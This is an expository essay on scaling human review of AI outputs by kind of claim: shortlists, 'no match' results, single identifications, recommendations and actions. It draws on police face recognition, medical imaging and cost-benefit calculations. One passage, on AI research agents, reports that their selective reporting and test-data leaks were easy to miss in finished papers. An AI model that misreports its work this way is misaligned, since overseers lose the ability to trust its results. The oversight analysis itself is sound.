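# Matching the depth of review to the kind of claim an AI system makes

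## The kinds of claim an AI output can make

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and adds that an organisation has to assign people to it. Much of this work is review, in which a person checks an output before, or sometimes after, anyone relies on it. Review takes time, so anyone who runs an AI system at scale has to decide which outputs to check carefully, which to check briefly and which not to check. Laws and internal policies often decide this by field of use, so medicine and policing get a lot of oversight and film suggestions get almost none. Another way is to decide by what the output asserts or does.

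Police face search shows why that might matter. An officer submits a photo of an unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera, and software compares the face with a database of known people. The FBI runs one such service, which searches over 30 million photos and returns a list of 2 to 50 candidates, according to *Face Recognition Technology* (2016), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An officer might therefore have twenty faces to look through. A search tool with different settings might return a single name for the same photo, or no match. A vendor could add a line advising arrest, and a live version of the tool can alert patrols directly.

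New Orleans has had something close to that last version. According to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025), a private camera network called Project NOLA scanned the streets and sent possible matches to officers' phones in real time. The police paused this in April 2025. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025) that officers would get no real-time alerts until the department knew it was within the law. The software still scans passers-by continuously. In the arrangement that SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?* describes, the alerts go first to Project NOLA's own staff, who may then notify the police.

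A single setting can also change what a search returns. UK police run around 25,000 face searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photos, according to the UK government. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, and they raised the minimum score a face needed to appear in the results. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 more searches would return "no match" instead of a list of faces, from the same photos and database.

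These outputs come from the same field but fail differently. A system that lists twenty possible matches is working as intended even when nineteen of them are the wrong people, but a system that gives a single name has made a serious error if it names the wrong person. Should a reviewer spend the same effort on both?

### Tiers by field of use

A domain-based tier sets the level of oversight by field of use, whatever the output contains. The EU AI Act's *Annex III*, a prominent example, lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for a listed use is normally subject to the Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight. According to the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for these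 systems apply from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system is in the high-risk tier, and a provider can't leave the tier just by adding a human reviewer. Two face-search systems could return the same twenty candidates or the same single name, yet be treated differently under the list's biometric entry. The entry covers a system that searches a database for a burglary suspect's face taken from a CCTV image. It doesn't cover a system that runs a similar search with a mugshot from the custody suite, because the suspect took an active part in the photo, though another entry might still cover that system.

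The kind of output does matter for an exemption. A provider can take a listed system out of the tier if it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Two further routes cover tools that polish finished human work and tools that spot departures from past decisions. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission's distinctions here have little to do with the field. Software that converts scanned visa documents to text and marks exact duplicates can qualify, but not if it ranks the documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful". Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions can count as preparation, but making a specific recommendation on the case can't.

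This is a rough way of sorting by kind of claim, since a system is either in the tier or out of it. Inside the tier, the Act leaves the amount of checking mostly open, apart from a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which is covered in "Checking a definite identification". In a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that oversight under the Act must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It is mainly up to the provider to work out what this means.

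A law has good reason to work this way, because a provider has to classify a system before selling it, when it knows the field but hasn't seen the outputs. The hospital or police force that uses the system sees each output and can sort more finely. Sorting by kind of claim is therefore mostly a job for the organization using the system, which can do it within a tier without replacing the tier.

### Five kinds of claim and five depths of review

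A shortlist offers several candidates, ranked or not, for a person to choose from or reject. A negative result reports that a search found nothing, that a case is normal, or that a candidate has been ruled out. A definite identification names one person, object or diagnosis as the answer. A recommendation sets out what someone should do but leaves them to do it. An action is a step the AI system carries out itself, with or without prior approval.

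Police rules often try to ensure that face search results are treated only as a shortlist of possible matches. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that a search alone doesn't give US police a positive identification. The UK government classes search results as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to compare the faces by eye and look for corroboration before they act. An output with this status is a lead, which may start an inquiry but may not by itself justify a decision.

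A false positive is a report of something that isn't there, such as a match with the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is there, such as a wanted man whose photo was in the database. Many systems use a threshold, the minimum score a candidate needs. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the threshold in some live police systems.

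Error rates also depend on the denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 potential match alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Both figures seem to describe the same ten errors. Ten false alerts in 2,077 is about one in 208, while ten errors at a rate of 0.0003% implies a base of about three million, which must be the faces that passed the cameras. An officer who receives an alert needs the first rate, and someone deciding whether to walk down the street might care more about the second. Neither rate covers false negatives, because nobody counted the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

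Review depth is how much checking an output gets, starting from none. A spot check is a review of a random sample of outputs. In a quick confirmation, a person looks at each output and accepts or rejects it. In an independent review, a second person works from the original evidence rather than the first conclusion. The review is blind if this person doesn't know the first conclusion.

Suppose a face search names one man. In a quick confirmation, an officer views the man's photo next to the CCTV still and clicks yes or no. In an independent review, a colleague makes a fresh comparison with the still and writes down the reasons, but may well have heard what the software found. In a blind review, the colleague gets the still and several photos, with no sign of which one the software picked.

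The deeper reviews exist largely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an older definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Quick confirmation is the most vulnerable to this bias because the reviewer starts from the answer. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs. Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed, since operators have caught machine errors in some settings and missed them in others.

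### Stages and levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, wrote a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between people and computers. People usually cite the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave in 2000 in their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts first, informing the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

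Several kinds of claim fit naturally on this scale. A shortlist sits at level 2 or 3, a recommendation at level 4, and an action anywhere from 5 to 10. A negative result can end an inquiry as firmly as any decision, but it has no obvious place on the scale because the scale describes how people and computers choose what to do, and a negative result gives them no options to choose from.

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In New Orleans, the cameras automatically gather faces and the software automatically compares them, while the pause on direct alerts returned some of the choosing to people. The analysis stage produces negative results and definite identifications, the choice stage produces recommendations, and the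 execution stage consists of actions. A shortlist of possible suspects comes from the analysis stage, and a shortlist of possible next steps comes from the choice stage.

Critics have objected that a single scale makes it look as if more automation always means less human control, and Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A more practical problem for someone designing reviews is that the levels describe how much the computer does, but not how its output could be wrong, which a reviewer also has to know.

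### Sorting an output

Three questions are enough to classify most outputs by the kind of claim they make: what would make the output wrong, what is left for the person to decide, and what happens if nobody objects.

How an output could be wrong determines where the reviewer should look. Comparing the two photos might reveal that an identification names the wrong person, but studying the candidates on a shortlist won't reveal that the right one is missing.

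What is left to decide is harder to judge than it sounds, because a button marked "approve" can suggest more control than it gives. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a test from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a computation can consult. A consultation is real only if the person's reply can lead to different outputs, and the power to stop the process doesn't count. This gives three set-ups:

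- Trivial monitoring: the person can only stop the process. A route planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- Endpoint action: the person makes one real choice at the end. The planner shows the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and so on, and the driver picks.
- Involved interaction: person and machine go back and forth. The driver says they want to visit a sibling, the planner asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train.

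By this test, a single name with a yes/no button is trivial monitoring, however senior the reviewer. The reviewer can block the answer, which matters a great deal if it prevents a wrong arrest, but can't correct it.

On the older scale, a distracted supervisor who says nothing holds up the work at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

| Kind of claim | What would make it wrong | What is left to decide | If nobody objects |
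|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The right candidate is missing | Which candidate, if any | Usually nothing, since someone has to pick |
| Negative result | Something was there | Whether to keep looking | The inquiry stops |
| Definite identification | It is the wrong person, object or diagnosis | Whether to accept it | The name enters the file and others build on it |
| Recommendation | The step is a bad one, even if the facts are right | Whether to follow it | Nothing on paper, though staff may follow it by habit |
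| Action | Wrong step, wrong target or wrong moment | Whether to approve, veto or undo it | The step happens |

When the answers disagree with the label on the screen, the reviewer should rely on the answers. When an output fits two kinds of claim, it is safer to treat it as the kind that would have the worse result if nobody objected.

### Hard cases

A list with one entry should count as a definite identification, because the person can only accept or reject it. Some designs remove even that choice. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the software returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least some preset probability. If the set has several entries, a person chooses among them. If it has only one, that answer becomes the decision without human input. On some tasks, restricting people to the set makes the combined decisions of person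 and software more accurate.

The one-entry sets can be wrong more often than the preset probability suggests, because the basic guarantee covers all cases together. Suppose the preset probability is 95% and the software handles 1,000 cases. About 50 sets may then lack the correct answer, and all 50 could be one-entry sets. If there are 400 one-entry sets in total, one in eight would be wrong, and no person looks at any of them. A spot check of the one-entry sets would show whether this is happening.

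Lists also get shorter as people pass them on. The Perpetual Line-Up, a 2016 report on police face recognition in the US, describes FBI specialists who review search results and send only the top one or two photos to the agent on the case. The agent gets something very close to an identification instead of a shortlist, and can't see which candidates the specialist dropped. Each person who receives an output therefore has to decide again what kind of claim it makes.

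Now suppose the officer receives a ranked list of twenty candidates, and the top one scores 93%. In face search, that number is often a similarity score, which expresses how similar the software rates two photos. An officer can easily misread it as a 93% chance that this is the man. A large database makes the misreading worse. If strangers reached that score only once in a million comparisons, a search of 19 million custody photos would still return about 19 strangers.

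The Commission's draft gives a similar example, a "score 8/10 that this is Person A", and treats it as a way of finding out a suspect's likely identity. Records of how officers use such a list can show whether it is really a shortlist, which it is if they regularly pick lower entries or reject the whole list. If they nearly always take the top entry, the list is working as a definite identification and should be reviewed as one.

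A bare risk score is also awkward to review, because a single case can't show that it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that reads head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Suppose it gives 30%. If the patient turns out to be bleeding, the score wasn't necessarily wrong, because about 30 in every 100 patients with that score should be. To show that it was wrong, a reviewer would need the outcomes of many patients with similar scores. For a single scan, the reviewer can ask what the hospital does at 30%. If scans under 40% wait until morning, the score is working as a negative result. If scans over 25% trigger advice to call a surgeon, it is part of a recommendation. "When a lead is treated as a finding" returns to scores that work as decisions.

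A summary can be wrong as a whole even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an AI summary of a long patient record might cover the heart condition and medication accurately but leave out a lung nodule from an old scan. A doctor who relies on the summary will act as if there were nothing to know about the lungs, so every omission acts as a negative result. Checking each sentence against the record will find invented facts but not the missing nodule. To find that, the reviewer has to start from the record, list what matters, and then check whether the summary includes it. The Commission's exemption has a similar limit. Software that sorts visa documents into folders can qualify, but only if it doesn't filter out or hide any.

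Many outputs contain several kinds of claim. Suppose the CT tool produces one of each kind. Its report names an acute haemorrhage, finds no skull fracture, lists three possible causes and advises a call to neurosurgery, and the tool has already moved the scan to the front of the queue. A reviewer who signed off the whole report at once would give all five parts the same depth of review, probably whatever depth suits the part they noticed first. It is better to split the report and review each part according to the kind of claim it makes.

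The parts depend on each other, though. If there is no haemorrhage, the call to neurosurgery is pointless and another patient should have the place in the queue, so the haemorrhage needs at least as much checking as any claim that depends on it. The Commission similarly assesses linked components of a system together, so that a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a product into modules that look harmless. One review can also cover more than one of the five parts, since a radiologist who opens the scan to check the haemorrhage can look for the fracture at the same time.

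## How much review a claim is worth

A hospital that has split the CT report into five claims still has to decide how much time to spend reviewing each one. It could give "no skull fracture" ten seconds of a radiologist's attention, or ten minutes and a second radiologist.

On average, a review should prevent more loss than it costs. The loss it prevents is the chance that the claim is wrong, times the chance that the review catches the error, times the loss avoided by catching it. If 5% of claims are wrong, a review catches 30% of the errors, and each catch saves $2,000, the review saves an average of $30 per claim (0.05 × 0.30 × $2,000). It is then worth doing only if it costs less than $30 per claim.

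The reviewer's time isn't the only cost, because reviewers sometimes overturn outputs that were right. A radiologist who dismisses a real haemorrhage has made things worse than no review at all. With that included, a review is worth doing when:

> chance wrong × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of the review + (chance right × chance of overturning a right output × loss from doing so)

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Let q be the chance that a figure is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of review and r the chance that the figure is still wrong after review. Accepting the figure costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is better when q < 1 − r − c/L. The right confidence threshold therefore depends on the loss. Suppose review costs $5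 and leaves 2% of figures wrong. If a wrong figure costs $100, a reviewer should check any figure that is less than 93% likely to be right. If it costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 97.5%, and if it costs $5, review always costs more than accepting the figure.

A reviewer's wrong corrections matter most when the software is already accurate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies software that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm migrating salmon. Reviewing a set of predictions improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on that set. In the paper's data, the reviewer had to be right more than about 93% of the time, so a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

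### What the kind of claim changes

The first consideration is how likely the claim is to be wrong. The top candidate in a face search is also on the shortlist, so a single name is wrong at least as often as a list of twenty from the same search. Large databases add another source of wrong names, which "Checking a definite identification" covers. The chance that a negative result is wrong depends heavily on how often there is something to find. If one scan in 1,000 shows a fracture, even a tool that misses half the fractures wrongly reports "no fracture" only about once in 2,000 scans.

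The loss can differ even more. In the main scenario of Yu and colleagues, the loss from missing a dangerously warm day is 100 times the loss from doing a review, and the loss from a false alarm is three times that of a review. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction therefore deserves review once it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only above 33%. These thresholds differ even though the river, the software and the field are the same. They chose these values as an illustration, but any large gap between the loss from a miss and the loss from a false alarm has the same effect.

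A scheme that sends the most uncertain cases to reviewers can't account for this. In the simplest version of *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the value of a review peaks when the software gives a 50% probability and falls towards zero as the probability nears 0% or 100%. That works if all errors cost the same. With the river's costs, it is worth reviewing a "safe" prediction with a 2% chance of error but not a warning with a 30% chance.

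The rule counts the loss that review avoids, because some errors are hard to fix even after someone spots them. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable it is and how much it matters, then divide by the cost of review. A reviewer can use the source table to correct a wrong number in seconds. An answer that overstates how widely a finding applies is harder to correct, because the source may not show the right scope.

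Seeing an AI's reasoning and verdict helps people agree with it when it is right but makes it harder for them to catch its mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker had low confidence on 280 of the sentences. Where it was wrong on these, unaided workers were right 61.5% of the time, and workers who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did about as well, at 64.0%. Workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided workers. Where the fact-checker was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% unaided to 79.3% with evidence and 86% with evidence, reasoning and verdict.

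Offering a choice of answers may not solve this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

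Both experiments changed how the AI presented its help while people worked on the same kind of task. They are good evidence that presentation affects catch rates, but they don't give the catch rates for a face-search shortlist or a negative scan. An organization has to measure those itself, as "Testing whether the reviews catch errors" explains.

The kind of claim also affects how long review takes. Comparing one named man with a CCTV image takes minutes, while checking that a search missed nobody can mean repeating the search. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) points to another source of work. Someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the reading is a temperature, but someone reading AI-written text first has to work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference, an opinion, a story or a calculation, because each needs a different test. Labelling outputs by kind should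 save some of this work, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The quick check described earlier costs $5 and catches 30% of errors. An independent review costs $50 and catches 70%. Neither rejects correct outputs, and catching an error prevents the entire loss it would have caused.

| Output | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Net gain from quick check | Net gain from independent review | Best choice |
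|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 5% | $2,000 | $25 | $20 | Quick check |
| Definite identification | 15% | $20,000 | $895 | $2,050 | Independent review |
| Reversible action | 5% | $100 | −$3.50 | −$46.50 | Spot check |
| Irreversible action | 5% | $50,000 | $745 | $1,700 | Independent review |

The choice between these two reviews depends only on the expected loss, which is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. If the expected loss is below about $17 per output, neither review is worth its cost. Between that and $112.50, the quick check is better. Above $112.50, the independent review is better, because catching an extra 40 percentage points of errors is then worth more than the extra $45 it costs.

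The identification and the irreversible action are far above the upper line, with expected losses of $3,000 and $2,500, so even bad estimates would lead to the same choice. The shortlist, at $100, is a close call. If 6% of shortlists were wrong instead of 5%, independent review would have the higher net benefit, $34 against $31 for the quick check. If reviewers wrongly threw out 2% of the good shortlists, at a loss of $1,500 each, the average loss would be $28.50 per shortlist and neither review would be worth doing. The 30% catch rate is also generous here, because the reviewer has to notice that a face is missing. At a 5% catch rate, the quick check would only break even.

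For the reversible action, a spot check helps show whether the 5% error rate still holds, though the errors it catches won't justify the check on their own. If the rate rose above about 17%, a quick check of every action would be worth doing.

On these numbers, using independent review for everything would do almost as well as making the best choice in each row. With 100 outputs of each kind, the total net gain would be $372,350 instead of $377,500, before the cost of spot checks. The main benefit of choosing by row is a lower review bill, $10,500 instead of $20,000. Sorting outputs could therefore help an organization a lot if it is short of reviewers, but would help little if it has plenty.

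Most organizations will have to guess some of these inputs, and it is safer to guess too high an error rate than too low. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) modelled a worker who checks AI drafts and needs an average of five minutes to find an error. If the worker thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, checking takes about 12 minutes less per draft, but the extra errors leave the organization 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If the worker thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is, only about seven minutes are wasted. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the drafting system's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

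An organization also needs a lot of evidence to justify dropping a review. For the irreversible action, the quick check is worth doing unless fewer than about one action in 3,000 is wrong. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, the organization would need about 9,000 audited actions in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low.

### The argument for sorting by kind of claim

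The argument has four premises:

1. Reviewer time is limited, so it should go where it prevents the most loss.
2. The loss a review prevents, after costs, depends on the terms in the rule above.
3. Outputs from the same field, and even from the same system, can differ in those terms because of what they assert or do.
4. People can usually tell what an output asserts or does when it arrives, at little cost.

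If all four hold, an organization that sorts outputs by kind within a field can prevent more loss with the same review hours than one that sorts by field alone. The field still matters, because a shortlist of murder suspects needs more review than a shortlist of films, even though both are the same kind of claim.

Few people would dispute that reviewer time is limited, and the second premise is mostly arithmetic. The evidence that outputs differ within a field is uneven. Differences in the chance of error follow partly from logic, as with the single name and the list of twenty. The salmon example shows how much losses can differ, though its costs are invented. The evidence is weakest for catch rates. The fourth premise can also fail, as with the ranked list from which officers always take the top name.

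Critics could accept all this and still argue that the kind of claim is only a stand-in for consequences. Identifications get more review than shortlists because wrong identifications tend to do more harm, so the depth of review could depend directly on the harm. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) takes roughly this approach to deciding which AI systems need an outside evaluation. It recommends that lawmakers consider factors such as how severe and reversible the potential harm is, how autonomous the system is, how many people it affects and whether they can contest a decision. The same AI model might need an evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

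But reviewers often have to act before anyone knows the consequences. When a face search returns a name, the detective might find a solid alibi within the hour or arrest the man the next morning. The police force could estimate the average harm from past cases, but it would have to decide which cases to include. The obvious choice is earlier searches that also returned a single name, so the force would still be sorting by kind of claim.

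Two claims with the same stakes can also need different checks. Suppose that a named suspect and a "no match" result are equally likely to be wrong, and that either error would cost $20,000. A reviewer may catch a wrong name by comparing two photos, but a "no match" result leaves no second photo to compare. To find a missed match, someone would have to search again, perhaps with a better image or a lower threshold.

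Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, separate how well the evidence supports a claim from what happens if an institution relies on it. In their hiring example, software accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, but an employer reads a low score as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The employer has turned a forecast about leaving into a claim about character. A reviewer would have to notice that step to find the mistake, because knowing exactly how much the rejection would hurt the applicant wouldn't reveal it.

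The objection does hold against a scheme that sets the depth of review using only the kind of claim. The last two rows of the table are both actions with a 5% chance of error and the same available reviews. One is worth an independent review and the other isn't worth even a quick check, solely because an error in the first would cause 500 times the loss. A sensible scheme would use the kind of claim to choose the type of check and a default depth, then adjust the depth as reviewers learn more about the consequences. For actions, the default should also depend on whether someone can undo the step.

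### Proposals based on influence, consequence and stage

Several recent proposals combine some of these factors. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance, which the FDA still listed as a draft in June 2026, recommends matching oversight and testing to "model risk", a combination of model influence and decision consequence. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) explains that model influence is how much the AI output contributes compared with other sources of information. Decision consequence is how much a wrong decision would matter.

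BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the agency's example of a model that determines how patients taking a drug are monitored. Patients it labels low risk go home, and those it labels high risk are admitted to hospital. The FDA rates the model's influence as high because nothing else affects the choice, and the consequence as high because a patient wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction there.

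Classifying a model by risk is a sensible way to decide how thoroughly to test it. It is less helpful to someone reviewing the outputs, because every prediction comes from the same high-risk model. Wrongly rating a patient as high risk means an unnecessary hospital stay, but wrongly rating a patient as low risk could kill them. A hospital with few reviewers should probably start with the patients the model wants to send home.

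Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a grid of influence and consequence to set the level of human involvement. They rate loan approval high on both, so a loan officer makes the final decision. Predicting which students will struggle has high influence but medium consequence, so a teacher or counsellor checks each prediction before acting on it. Appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so the system runs by itself while staff watch for problems.

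Influence overlaps with the kind of claim, since a single name usually influences a decision more than a list of twenty names does. But the grid doesn't account for the catch rate, and more human involvement isn't always useful. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or control for safety-critical driving manoeuvres such as collision avoidance. A driver with half a second to respond would catch few errors, and waiting for the driver's response could cause a crash.

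*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) focuses more on what people can check. Where possible, software tests every output against a specification, and the remaining danger is that the specification doesn't match the real goal. Otherwise, people audit samples if they can judge them. Long, open-ended tasks get checkpoints, a check before any serious irreversible action, and automatic safeguards for events that move too fast for a person.

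*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes letting AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, explore freely during research, with heavier human review once they assert a result. The proposal relies on a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made in 1938 between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, which did no harm because the evidence came afterwards.

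Mo describes three depths of review: automated checks of properties such as consistency and format, human review of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims. Work would stop for a human check when an agent moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis. A drop in its confidence, unusual output or a set amount of computing would also trigger a check. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter review there.

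This fits the rule well, since a wrong idea that an agent drops the same night does very little harm, while a wrong published result can mislead other people for years. But exploration affects the chance that the final claim is wrong. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 set-ups overnight, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful through luck. About 500 will look successful even if none of them works, and a reviewer who sees only the best one can't tell that its success was luck. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI research systems by Luo and colleagues, who found that selective reporting and leaks of test data into training were easy to miss in the finished paper, and that reviewers needed the logs and code to detect them. Light review during exploration is therefore safe only if the system records everything it tried, and Mo acknowledges that storing such records costs money and can raise privacy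 problems.

### When reviewer hours run out

So far, we have applied the rule to each review separately. An organization with a fixed number of reviewer hours also has to consider what else a reviewer could do with the time. Yu and colleagues show that if every review takes equally long, the best policy is to rank outputs by how much a review would save and review them in that order until the hours run out or another review would save nothing. When reviews differ in length, the ranking should use savings per hour.

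Suppose an hour of review costs $50, so that in the worked example a quick check takes six minutes and an independent review takes an hour. With 100 outputs of each kind, the best choices in the table would take 210 hours, but the organization has only 60. If it spends them all on independent reviews of identifications, it covers 60 of the 100 and prevents $126,000 of losses. If it first gives every identification and every irreversible action a quick check, it uses 20 hours and prevents $165,000. The other 40 hours are enough to upgrade 44 of the identifications to independent review, raising the total to about $218,000. The shortlists get no review, although a quick check of each would still be worth its cost.

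When reviewers are short of time, shallow reviews of many outputs can therefore be better than deep reviews of a few, but only if the quick check catches enough errors. An independent review takes ten times as long as a quick check and catches 70% of errors, so the quick check has to catch more than 7% to prevent more loss per hour. If reviewers click "yes" on nearly everything, the organization would do better to drop the quick checks and review fewer outputs properly.

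An hour of reviewer time is worth more when the queue is long, because everything else has to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that reviews AI drafts and can choose which ones to check. In their model, the team should check a draft only if its chance of error exceeds a threshold, which equals the value of reviewer time divided by the product of the loss from an error and the effectiveness of review. When they made risky drafts more common, the queue grew, reviewer time became more valuable, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The team therefore let more risky drafts through as the work became riskier, even though the reviewers weren't lazy or biased.

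Ranking by savings can also leave whole types of error unchecked. Park and colleagues tested this with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by their measure of review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 43 of the errors were fixable with the first ranking and 102 with the second. However, the second ranking covered 93% of the altered numbers and none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. It also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The fixes came from set rules rather than human reviewers, but an organization that ranks by savings could easily leave its negative results unchecked in the same way, because they are slow to check and rarely wrong. Keeping some hours for random spot checks of low-ranked outputs would at least show the organization what it is missing.

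Naito looks at systems that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and academic journals, where AI lets the volume of submissions grow faster than the staff. If the total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review, for example by capping submissions per person. A hospital that reads its own patients' scans may be able to keep up, because the number of patients limits the number of outputs.

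## Checking shortlists and "nothing found" results

Shortlists and negative results are both hard to review because the reviewer sees only what the system returned, and the most serious mistake is usually something it left out. To check either one, the reviewer has to find out how good the search was.

### Two ways to run a face search

The same face recognition software can produce both kinds of claim. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes two ways of using it. In an investigation, such as a search with a crime scene photo, the threshold is zero, so the software returns as many candidates as the operator asked for, however weak the resemblance. In the other use, which NIST calls identification, the software returns only candidates who score above a high threshold. A licensing office might use this to catch people applying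 for a second driving licence. Most applicants are honest, so the correct result is usually an empty list.

In an investigative search, someone always has to review the candidate list, because the software returns a full list whether or not the person is in the database. (NIST therefore puts the software's false positive rate at 100% for these searches.) In a licence check, staff normally step in only after an alert, so nobody reviews the empty results, which is where any missed fraudster would be.

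An empty result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two photos can get a low score because they show different people, or because they show the same person and one is blurred. NIST warns that the algorithms "are not built to do exclusion". It found that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score no higher than a false match would get. A reviewer with the full list would have seen that person, but a search with a strict threshold would have returned nothing.

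Full lists have the opposite problem. Suppose the right man is in the database for 60% of searches, and the software lists him in 95% of those. Out of 100 lists, 57 then include him and 43 contain only wrong people, but every list has somebody at the top. Better software would hardly help, because in 40 of those 43 cases the man isn't in the database. Officers therefore need to be free to reject the whole list, without pressure to choose someone from it. "When a lead is treated as a finding" covers arrests that began with such lists.

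The same arithmetic shows how much a second search could gain. If an officer correctly rejects a list, there is still a 7% chance (3 in 43) that the man is in the database. With a bad photo, the software might list him only 60% of the time when he is in the database. Then 64 lists in 100 would lack him. He would be in the database in 24 of those 64 cases, which raises the chance to 38%.

Real photos can be much worse than that. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) blurred or shrank mugshots and tested whether software could tell if the person was in a database. With a threshold set using good photos, the software recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the database when their images were reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, the worst quality tested, though it still correctly rejected almost everyone who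 wasn't. If the man had a 60% chance of being in the database before such a search, a "no match" result only lowers it to just under 60%.

Pangelinan and colleagues recommend running ten separately trained versions of a matcher and checking whether they all rank the same person first. When all ten agreed, the name was right 97% to 100% of the time, even on the worst images. But on those images they agreed for only 28% to 46% of the people in the database, depending on its make-up. Disagreement is therefore much weaker evidence that someone is missing from the database when the photo is bad. Suppose again that there is a 60% chance the man is in the database. Using the results for the database with one photo per person, disagreement on a good photo cuts that chance to well under 1%, but on the worst photos it cuts it only to about 53%.

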